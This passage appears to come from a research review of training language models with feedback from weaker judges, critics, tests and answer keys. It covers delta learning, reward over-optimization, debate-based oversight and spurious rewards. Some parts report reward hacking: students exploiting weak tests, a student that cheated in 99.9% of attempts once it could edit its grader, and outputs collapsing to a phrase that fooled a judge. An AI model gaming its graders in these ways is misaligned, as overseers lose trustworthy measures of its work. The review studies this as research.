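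The student's improvement may not depend much on whether the weak judge chooses correctly. The separate reward model gave an untrained student an average score of about 2.2, and a student trained on all the judge's choices 4.8. Tao and Li then trained a student only on the pairs where the judge had contradicted people. In these pairs, the answers the judge preferred were slightly worse on average than the ones it rejected, yet the student still scored 4.0, achieving almost 70% of the improvement that came from training on all the choices.

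But before learning from the comparisons, each student was fine-tuned on the preferred answers. A model that has only learned to continue text would probably improve a lot from training on any reasonable conversation, whichever answer the judge preferred. If so, most of the improvement didn't depend on the judge. This would also help explain why the judge's size made so little difference.

Tao and Li's results therefore seem to conflict with those of Burns and colleagues partly because the experiments measured different things. Burns and colleagues tested how accurately a student model predicted people's choices, while Tao and Li tested the quality of the answers a student wrote. A student can learn to write decent answers from judgements that are too crude to settle close comparisons.

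Gains from a strong judge's feedback can also be hard to interpret when a weaker model wrote the demonstrations used for fine-tuning. The student may improve with feedback only because it is getting its first access to the stronger model's knowledge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) examines whether gains from AI feedback depend on a judge that is stronger than the demonstrator. To answer this question, developers need to compare the stronger model's feedback with demonstrations written by that same model. Otherwise they may credit feedback with an improvement that better demonstrations alone would have produced.

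### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built preference data without strong models. They started from Tülu 3, an openly published method for training chatbots, which collects answers from models with up to about 70 billion parameters and uses GPT-4o to judge them, at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead generated one answer to each prompt with a 3-billion-parameter model and another with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always counted the larger model's answer as the better one.

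An 8-billion-parameter student trained by DPO on these pairs, which no judge had read, averaged 63.4 on 11 tests, compared with 57.2 before this training and 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 data. When the researchers had GPT-4o choose between the same answers, it agreed with the rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its choices gave an average of 62.9. For this purpose, labels based only on which model wrote each answer were as useful as a strong judge's choices.

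The 3-billion-parameter model is weak in size, but its abilities differ from the student's in both directions:

| Test | Student before | Model that wrote the preferred answers | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
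| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The large gain in mathematics could be ordinary learning from a model that was better at it. The gain in instruction following is harder to explain that way, because the smaller model started out worse than the student, and the student ended up well ahead of it. The gains in factual recall and reading were small, which is plausible if training can't add many facts that neither model knows. The student got slightly worse at programming, although the smaller model was better at it. A pair of models that was clearly weaker overall, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, still raised the student's average by 2.1 points.

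In an earlier test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers from older models, all weaker than it. Fine-tuning it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They also trained the model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller related model, which raised its average to 64.3. Reversing that preference lowered the average to 63.2. These differences are small, but the drop after the reversal makes it less likely that training on any pairs would have raised the score.

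A simplified example shows why the difference between two weak answers can be informative. Each model is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the truth points along the first axis. For a yes-or-no task of the kind Geng and colleagues analyse, a model's accuracy is 1 − (its angle from the truth / 180°). The student is at (0.8, 0.6), which makes it right about 80% of the time. The better teacher is at (0.6, 0.8) and is right about 70% of the time, while the worse one is at (0.3, 0.95) and is right about 60% of the time.

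Adding the better teacher's arrow to the student's gives (1.4, 1.4) and lowers the student's accuracy to 75%. Subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from the better teacher's cancels most of the error they share and leaves (0.3, −0.15). Adding this difference to the student's arrow gives (1.1, 0.45) and raises the student's accuracy to about 88%, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

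The method fails if the teachers' errors don't cancel. If the worse teacher were (0.3, −0.95), it would be just as accurate as before, but the difference would be (0.3, 1.75). That would magnify the student's error and reduce its accuracy to about 64%. Geng and colleagues prove that such combinations are rare when the arrows have many dimensions and the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the teachers' errors may not always be unrelated to the student's.

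The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven related models. A bigger difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers generally helped, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little, which fits the idea that competence matters only up to a certain level. But training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The probability of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during this training, and the researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers.

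Other recent methods, such as Direct-OPD by Liang and colleagues, apply the same idea to reasoning. In Direct-OPD, a small model first learns by reinforcement learning, and the change in its behaviour then becomes a reward for a larger model. If the small model's probability of writing a certain step has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, the larger model receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, for writing it. Because the reward depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the small model's old weaknesses partly cancel out. But the small model's reinforcement learning still needs a reward, so a weak model can pass on what it learned from an answer key but doesn't remove the need for one.

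A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues also shows that a model can overshoot when it learns from preference pairs that more of something is better, but not when to stop. Their student normally divided its answers into about six sections with bold headings. After it was trained to prefer answers with three sections to answers with two, it wrote an average of 81 sections, making nearly every word a heading.

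### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against a reward model can go wrong much as it did with the earlier judge that accepted persuasive wrong answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the reward model's score strictly lowers true quality.

The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). People are too expensive to consult throughout training, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for them. The experiments tracked the gold model's scores for students' answers as the students trained against imperfect reward models. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each student had moved from its starting point. It is 0 when the probabilities of all answers are unchanged and grows as the student favours answers it would rarely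 have given before.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score roughly follows

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero shows that true quality peaks when log d = α/β − 1. By the time d is 2.7 times as large as that, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large, the whole gain has gone.

The table gives the gain in true quality for two invented judges. Both have α = 1, but the error term β is 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other.

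| KL divergence | Gain with the worse judge | Gain with the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | −1.5 | 4.2 |

After a little training, the two judges look equally good. With more training, one makes the student worse than it was at the start, while the other still helps. Experiments that show no difference between weak and strong judges may therefore have been too short. Tao and Li's experiment might be an example, although they didn't report how quality changed over longer training.

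The constants varied fairly regularly with the size of the reward model, so the judge's capability partly explains when decline begins. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the original work didn't find a clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) finds that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, rises and falls in the same way under DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula above fits those results well, but so does a simple parabola in d, so they are weak evidence for its exact shape. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Students relied more on length as a shortcut when they were smaller or were kept closer to their starting point.

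Burns and colleagues evaluated their weakly supervised reward models only on fixed pairs of answers. They leave it to future work to train a student against such a reward model and test whether the reward model's judgements stay accurate when training rewards the student for exploiting their flaws.

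## Written criticism from weaker models

A judge that picks the wrong answer passes its mistake on to the student. Mistakes in written criticism might do less harm, because a strong student can ignore advice that makes no sense and may need only a small hint to improve. Jin and colleagues based their method on this hope.

### Small critics and larger students

The first experiment tested critiques without training the student. The student answered a question, the critic read the question and answer and wrote a critique, and the student revised its answer. On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the critic solved 40% by itself and the student solved 71.7%. After revising with the critic's comments, the student solved 75%.

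That is a rise from 43 problems to 45, which could easily be luck. A model with 3.8 billion parameters also criticised one with 14 billion on two other tests, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit.

| Test | One answer | One answer, revised after a critique | At least one right in 16 answers | At least one right in 8 revised answers |
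|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |

The last two columns account for the extra work of revision, since a student that writes eight answers and revises each has written sixteen. On this comparison, critiques did not help with mathematics, helped slightly with science and helped a lot with following instructions. The science gain is doubtful because extra guesses help on multiple-choice questions and single-answer accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points.

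It's also unclear how much of this came from the critic, because Jin and colleagues never had the student revise without a critique. A student that rereads an instruction to write fewer than 100 words and notices that it wrote 130 can fix its answer whatever the critic said.

Another of their tests suggests that this happened often. For each question, they chose a critique of one of the student's answers and gave it to the student with all of its answers to that question. In the "worst" version, they chose a critique that had led the student to make a correct answer wrong, if there was one. On IFEval, the student still got at least one of 16 answers right 88.0% of the time with these critiques, compared with 90.8% when each answer had its own critique and 77.8% with no revision. The worst critiques therefore produced nearly four-fifths of the gain. Many of them were presumably harmless, because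 for some prompts no critique had made a correct answer wrong, but it's hard to credit most of the gain to the critic's insight.

The content of the critique mattered more on the science questions. The worst critiques brought the figure down to 83.3%, slightly below the 83.8% without revision, while critiques that had led to a successful correction raised it to 92.4%. A weak critic can evidently mislead a strong student on questions that the student can't easily check. But the researchers used the correct answers to tell the best critiques from the worst. A developer who relies on a weak critic because nobody knows the answers couldn't do that.

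### Learning to do without the critic

Jin and colleagues then trained students to behave without a critique as they had with one. Suppose a student has written "166 + 100 =" for the problem about multiples of 6 and 10. Without help, it gives "266" a probability of 0.9. With the critique "check whether any number is in both lists", it gives "266" only 0.3. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over every token of the original answer. If we lump all other continuations together, the divergence at this token is

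0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.79,

and it falls to 0.09 once the unaided student gives "266" a probability of 0.5. After each round of training, the student writes new answers and the critic criticises those, so the criticism is always about the student's current mistakes.

In the science experiment, a critic with 1.7 billion parameters helped train a student with 4 billion on 129 GPQA questions. The student's accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% before training to 42.7% after the best of ten rounds, but fell to 39.3% by the last. Picking the best of ten noisy scores exaggerates the gain. The ten rounds averaged 40.5%, so about 2 points is a fairer estimate of the improvement than 4.5. The training also looked unstable, because the loss rose throughout.

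The instruction-following results are more convincing. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. That's about two-thirds of the improvement from critiques when the student could read them. The student may simply have learned to check its answers against the instructions, which would be useful but wouldn't require much from the critic.

Because the researchers used the answer key to filter the critiques, a critic with poor judgment could produce a good training set as long as some of its advice happened to be right. The filter is also a weak test of the advice. On a four-option question, a student that switches at random from a wrong answer has a one in three chance of choosing the right one, and the filter also allows critiques of answers that were already right. To measure what the weak critic added, the researchers would need to train another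 student with the same filter but a fixed instruction to check its work. Without that comparison, the experiments provide stronger evidence that revision helps than that weak critics help.

### Accurate critics that don't help

A critic can sort right answers from wrong ones and still give the student no useful feedback. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned critics on about 10,000 critiques by a larger model, all of which reached the right verdict. Each critic started as a copy of the student it would criticise. The students attempted problems from the 2025 AIME and revised the answers that the critic rejected.

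For one student, Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning raised the critic's accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the student scored only 15.0% with the fine-tuned critic, compared with 14.4% with no critic. An accuracy of 80.6% is not high for this student, which gets about 86% of the problems wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would probably have scored higher.

The other student is a better test, because it solves 49.2% of the problems. An unmodified copy of the student, acting as critic, judged 71.5% of the answers correctly and raised the student's score to 52.1%. The fine-tuned critic judged 78.9% correctly but raised the score only to 51.4%. Tang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned critics often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. They tended to point out an error without saying how to correct it, or just to repeat what the problem asked for.

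The researchers then trained critics by reinforcement learning. At first a critic earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. Later it could also earn a revision reward. For example, if it rightly rejected an answer and six of the student's eight revisions were correct, it earned another 0.75. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Critic | Student's score after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
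| Fine-tuned on a larger model's critiques | 15.0% |
| Then 600 steps of reinforcement learning on verdicts | 18.5% |
| Then 300 more steps on verdicts | 19.6% |
| Or 300 more steps on verdicts and revisions | 21.2% |

The revision reward added 1.6 points over the same amount of further training on verdicts. But rewarding verdicts alone had already produced about three-quarters of the improvement, so judging and helping are less separate than the fine-tuning experiment suggests. During reinforcement learning, this critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and it became much better at finding the first wrong step in a solution, even without labels for individual steps. A critic can copy another model's verdicts with only superficial reasoning, but when it is rewarded for its results on hard problems, it is more likely to check the working and so have something specific to tell the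 student.

The revision reward may also encourage the critic to solve the problem and hint at the answer, which would make its solving ability more important. Since these critics began as copies of their students, the experiment doesn't show whether a much weaker model could learn to give equally good advice. One of the trained critics, with 14 billion parameters, did help larger models, but only by rejecting some of their answers before a majority vote, not by giving advice. This raised the accuracy of QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, by 1.5 points.

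Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found another good judge that made a poor critic. In *CompassJudger-2*, they compared their judge of the same name with RISE-Judge, which also has 7 billion parameters. The two scored similarly on RewardBench, a common test of judging (91.0 and 88.2). Three chatbots then used each judge's critiques to revise their answers to open-ended requests. All three improved with CompassJudger-2's critiques, but with RISE-Judge's, two got worse by about 2 points and the third barely changed.

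A harder test of judging might have predicted this. On JudgeBench, which depends more on recognizing factual and logical errors, RISE-Judge scored 40.5 and CompassJudger-2 scored 63.1. Specialized training may also have damaged RISE-Judge's other abilities. It scored 44.2 on IFEval, while the chatbot its developers started from scored 73.2. Someone choosing a critic by its score on an easy judging test could miss both problems.

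### Students that follow bad advice

The case for weak critics assumes that a strong student can tell good advice from bad. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied what students do with advice during long programming tasks. Their critic reads the student's work every few steps, and whenever the student repeats itself, runs into errors or reports that it has finished. It can stay silent or send a note about one problem, with a suggested correction and a way to check whether the problem is fixed. The usual critic was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the four students were smaller or less capable models.

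With the critic's notes, stronger students were more likely than weaker ones to solve tasks they had never solved without the critic. They were also more likely to fail tasks they had always solved, which weaker students rarely did. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger students act on advice more readily, whether or not they need it. Some of the changes in both directions must be luck, since a student that fails a task a few times in a row may well solve it on the next attempt.

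This counts against using weak critics, which presumably give more bad advice. The students might have been more sceptical of a weak critic, but the experiment didn't test that.

One remedy is to hold back doubtful advice. Before a note reaches the student, the critic's model checks in a separate step whether the visible evidence supports it. A similar check decides whether a problem has been fixed. Qwen3.8-27B solved 65.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 without a critic, 68.5% with a critic but neither check, and 73.8% with the full method. Removing the checks also cut the gain from 8.9 points to 4.5 on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, and from 4.0 to 3.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. The checks have the same purpose as Jin and colleagues' filter but don't use the correct answers. However, they need a model that can assess evidence, which a weak critic may be unable to do.

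How much the critic needs to know seems to depend on the student. Two of the stronger students, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE with a copy of itself as the critic, at least as much as with Anthropic's Claude. On the two easier benchmarks, the weakest student, Qwen3.5-9B, gained at most 2.7 points from criticising itself and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's criticism. It solved nothing on DeepSWE with any critic.

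Competent students therefore improved a lot when given timely reminders of things they already knew, which supports the idea that the student can supply most of the competence. But none of the critics was weaker than its student. Self-criticism also uses extra computing power, and an unaided student given the same amount might have caught some of the mistakes too.

Mei and colleagues also found that criticism can improve a student permanently. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on work it had done on 67 tasks with notes from Qwen3.8-27B. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on Qwen3.8-27B's work on the same tasks.

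| Training | Unfamiliar SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| On the student's own criticised work | 38.9% | 25.8% |
| On the critic's work | 39.5% | 7.9% |

The students worked without a critic in these tests. Criticism improved their performance on the target task about as much as demonstrations did, without ruining their performance on a benchmark with a different format. This is probably because the students practised correcting their own mistakes in their own style, whereas the stronger model's work rarely contains those mistakes. Criticism had a clear advantage over demonstration, but the critic was much better at the task than the students.

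### Critics that fall behind

A fixed critic may become less useful as its student improves. Early in training, a student makes crude mistakes that general hints can fix, but later mistakes are harder to find. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *No More Stale Feedback*, using four simulated environments in which models shop online, do household tasks, run science experiments or search for answers to questions.

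The critic and the student began as copies of the same small model. In each round the student attempts a task, the critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the student tries again with each one. The student learns from the scores of its new attempts. The critic learns from how much they improved, earning

ln[(1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′)],

where s is the score before the critique and s′ the score after it. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The formula therefore rewards a critic for finding the last subtle faults in work that is already good.

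The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic, and with a version in which the critic never changed.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B, no critic | Fixed critic | Updated critic | Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | Fixed critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
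| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| Searching | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

Updating the critic helped in every case. Compared with no critic, a fixed critic raised the score in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in the other three, by 9 to 11 points in the science experiments. Li, Jiang and colleagues think the student relied too much on advice that no longer fitted its mistakes.

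This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of falling behind, because the fixed critic had also never been trained to criticise and may have been poor from the beginning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to train a critic for a while and then stop updating it. Two other findings suggest that critics fall behind. In the shopping environment, students with a fixed critic did well early on and then improved more slowly than students with an updated one. The common causes of failure, as described by Gemini 2.5 Pro, also changed during training.

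If critics do go out of date, testing a weak critic once before training gives little evidence of how useful it will be later. Updating the critic could help, but in this method that requires an accurate score for every attempt. A developer with such scores can already train the student without a critic, as the first column for each student shows.

### Criticism addressed to a judge

A critic can advise a judge instead of the student, and the judge's verdict then becomes the training signal. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model (the proposer) writes a solution and an argument for it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, writes a response agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The experiments compare this setup with "consultancy", in which the judge receives only the proposer's solution and argument.

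The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct solutions and for recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge gets little credit for always giving the same verdict.

| Strong model | Judge | Tasks | Judge's solving ability | Gain from adding a critic | Judge's checking rate, consultancy → debate |
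|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

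The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first gain was only 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge performed better on its own with that prompt.

The judge's solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 13% of the puzzles but made good use of the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solves 59% of the programming problems and got no benefit, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The pairings that benefited were those where the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could after seeing only the solution. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, even though it was considerably better at checking solutions than at producing them. Being able to check solutions it can't produce is therefore not enough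 to make a critic useful, because it must also check them better than the model it advises.

The judges in those two pairings also changed their behaviour when a critic was added. The checking rate in the table is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B mostly summarized what the two sides had said. In the three successful pairings, the judges kept checking, and their verdicts became about as accurate as the critic's.

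Elasky and colleagues treat the critic's advantage and the judge's checking as two parts of one condition. They had only five pairings, and in each one both parts held or both failed, so their data can't show whether one part alone would be enough. They also identified the condition from the same results it explains, so it needs testing on new pairings.

Adding a second independent proposer instead of a critic didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the improvement came from criticism and not just from more text. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so skipping the later rounds could save compute.

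Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges in the successful pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, while rejecting about as many correct ones as before. The earlier formula for a judge that errs at random implies that this would speed up training somewhat. But the researchers measured only the verdicts' accuracy and never trained a student on them. A student might also learn to write wrong solutions that the critic misses, and the critics already erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions.

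Earlier debate experiments had mixed results, which may be partly because judges differed in how much of the source text they could see. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and its advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. They also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversaw, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew.

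### Human ideas for automated researchers

People are starting to become the weak critic, particularly when they advise AI systems that do research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether experts' ideas help such systems. Their automated researchers were agents running Claude Opus 4.8, told to find training methods that reduce failures such as deception or flattery in small models without making the models less capable.

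Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a literature survey, proposed a method, ran it for about half an hour and saw how much it had improved the model on several tests. Then they tried again, sharing results with each other. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on these tests, so a method scored zero if any test showed no improvement.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven failures the ideas covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, for example, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

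The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' top method was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well partly by luck. The result shows that the agents could find better methods by repeated trial than experts could by thinking, but it doesn't show that the experts knew less.

The experiment on advice is more relevant here. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, describes 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas. The agents had to try the idea faithfully first, and could then modify it or abandon it for something better. Another 30 runs on the same failures started without a human idea. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

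Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't test whether human ideas help in general, because both groups had read the same literature, much of it presumably written by people. A researcher's idea may have added little to what the agents had just read. The agents also got an accurate score after every attempt, which let them drop a poor idea quickly and find a good one without help. Advice might help more on problems where success is harder to measure, such as deciding which failures to study.

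The experts' ideas also weren't criticism, because the experts never saw what the agents had tried. Like the Word Scramble players, they could give only general advice. An expert who looked through an agent's failed attempts might notice a mistake that the agent keeps making. To test this, researchers could give experts an hour to review the agents' results halfway through a run, then compare the rest of that run with one in which the agents were told to review their own work instead.

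## Feedback from sources that cannot do the task

Anthropic's automated researchers could tolerate bad advice because a program scored every method they tried, even though the program could not have invented one. Developers often train models on similar feedback, from sources that cannot do the task. Usually someone competent has already done the difficult part, such as stating the problem precisely or writing down the answer. In a few experiments nobody had, and some student models still improved, which makes other training results harder to interpret.

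### Proof checkers and tests

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel does the checking, and it can verify theorems that it has no means of proving. Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "a is even" means that a = m + m for some number m. The proof takes m from the first number and n from the second, and uses m + n for the sum. The kernel then confirms that (m + m) + (n + n) equals (m + n) + (m + n) by applying the rules of arithmetic that the proof refers to. It doesn't have to find m + n itself. The kernel checks proofs with thousands of steps in the same way.

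AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, learned using feedback from the proof checker Lean. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof's neural network, which had already learned from human-written proofs, then tried to prove or disprove them. The network proposed one step at a time, and Lean computed what remained to be proved after each. When Lean accepted a complete proof, training made the network more likely to propose the steps in it, so the network could later handle harder statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof spent days practising on variations of each one. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

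People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and competence matters most in this step. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. In the earlier question about multiples of 6 or 10 up to 1,000, a translator who writes the range as 0 to 1,000 includes 0, which is a multiple of every number. Lean would then accept a proof that the answer is 234, and no proof that it is 233. If a translator writes contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and the student can prove the statement without solving the problem. One audit of five sets of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and others that nobody could prove.

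Mistranslation probably does less harm in training than in use. A statement that doesn't match its source is usually a genuine mathematical statement, so proving it is still practice. But someone who wants the answer to the original problem needs a faithful translation.

Tests for computer programs guarantee less than proofs. Suppose a student writes a program that counts the multiples of 6 or 10 up to any limit by adding the two separate counts. It correctly gives 3 for a limit of 12 and 6 for a limit of 25, but it first goes wrong at 30, which it counts twice. If none of the tests uses a limit of 30 or more, the program will pass them all. Such tests are most likely to come from someone who hasn't considered that a number can be a multiple of both 6 and 10.

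Gaps like this seem to be common. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, fell by up to 29% when researchers expanded its tests by a factor of 80. An automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks that involve repairing real software. When models write the missing tests, those tests can reject the correct repair, as 62% did in one study.

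Weak tests don't always ruin training, though. In one experiment, loopholes in the tests raised a student's reward by about 8 points but barely changed its accuracy on separate, stricter tests, and the problem didn't grow over 800 training steps. Students did much worse when they could edit the program that graded them. One ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. So training first requires the competence to protect the grader as well as to choose good tests.

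### Answer keys and rubrics

Even comparing a student's answer with an answer key takes some knowledge, for example that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checking programs accepted 54% to 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the number in the key was 10,000 or more.

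Language models handle differences in wording better, so developers often use them to compare long answers with a reference. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) asked finance professionals to write questions and reference answers and to grade models' responses. Without a correct reference answer, model judges agreed well with the professionals only on questions the judges could answer themselves. The small model Qwen2.5-7B, given the professionals' reference answers, agreed with the human graders more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given reference answers written by a model.

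This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that judges were about 95% accurate when told the right answer. A good reference can therefore replace most of the judge's own skill at the task when the judge only has to give a verdict. The judge must still recognize when a long response matches the reference in meaning, and it must reject nonsense. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon. When researchers trained a student against a judge with a similar weakness, 94% of the student's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

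Writing a rubric leaves more room for error than writing an answer key. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, student models scored 35.9 after training with rubrics written with access to reference answers, and 32.0 with rubrics written without them. In another experiment, reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it much less.

A good judge can't make up for a bad rubric. In a further medical experiment, a weak judge increasingly credited students with meeting criteria they hadn't met, and these errors rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges who compared the answers without seeing the rubric preferred the untrained student's answers on 78% of the prompts. The trained student had apparently learned to meet the listed criteria at the expense of things the rubric left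 out.

### Critics with and without the answers

It's less obvious that an answer key can replace skill in a critic, because a critic has to explain a mistake as well as notice it. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), using customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer, and shopping tasks on a simulated website. A student model attempts the tasks. A critic, Google's Gemma 4 31B, then reads every step and explains what was wrong with each incorrect one and what the student should have done instead. The student trains to produce both the criticism and the correction, and later does new tasks without a critic.

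The critic normally has privileged information, such as the correct actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden circumstances. Zeng and colleagues withheld this information and trained three smaller students again on the customer service tasks.

| Student | Before training | Critic without the information | Critic with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
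| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 44.7% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| Average | 38.2% | 45.5% | 53.0% |

Withholding the information from the critic lowered success by 7.5 percentage points on average, about half of the total gain from training. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered success by only 2.7 points if the critic kept the information. Knowing the answers therefore helped the critic more than being told what kinds of mistake to look for.

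However, this critic completed 65.1% of the customer service tasks unaided, more than any of the three students. Its own skill may therefore explain much of the gain that remained without the information. To test whether information can replace skill altogether, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a critic weaker than its student.

Zeng and colleagues tested a critic no stronger than its student by having Gemma 4 31B criticize its own work with the privileged information. Its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on shopping. The information is the obvious explanation, but they didn't run the same test without it, so we can't rule out that reviewing its own work would have helped even without the information.

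Most of the shopping gain didn't depend on written criticism either. Training Gemma 4 31B only on the corrected actions raised its success to 59.6% on shopping and 66.7% on customer service. The full method added another 1.4 points on shopping and 2.7 on customer service, but the tests had only 100 and 60 tasks. A second round of self-criticism lowered customer service to 65.4% and raised shopping slightly to 62.1%.

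### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested feedback that had no competence behind it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for mathematics, by reinforcement learning and changed only what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
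|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
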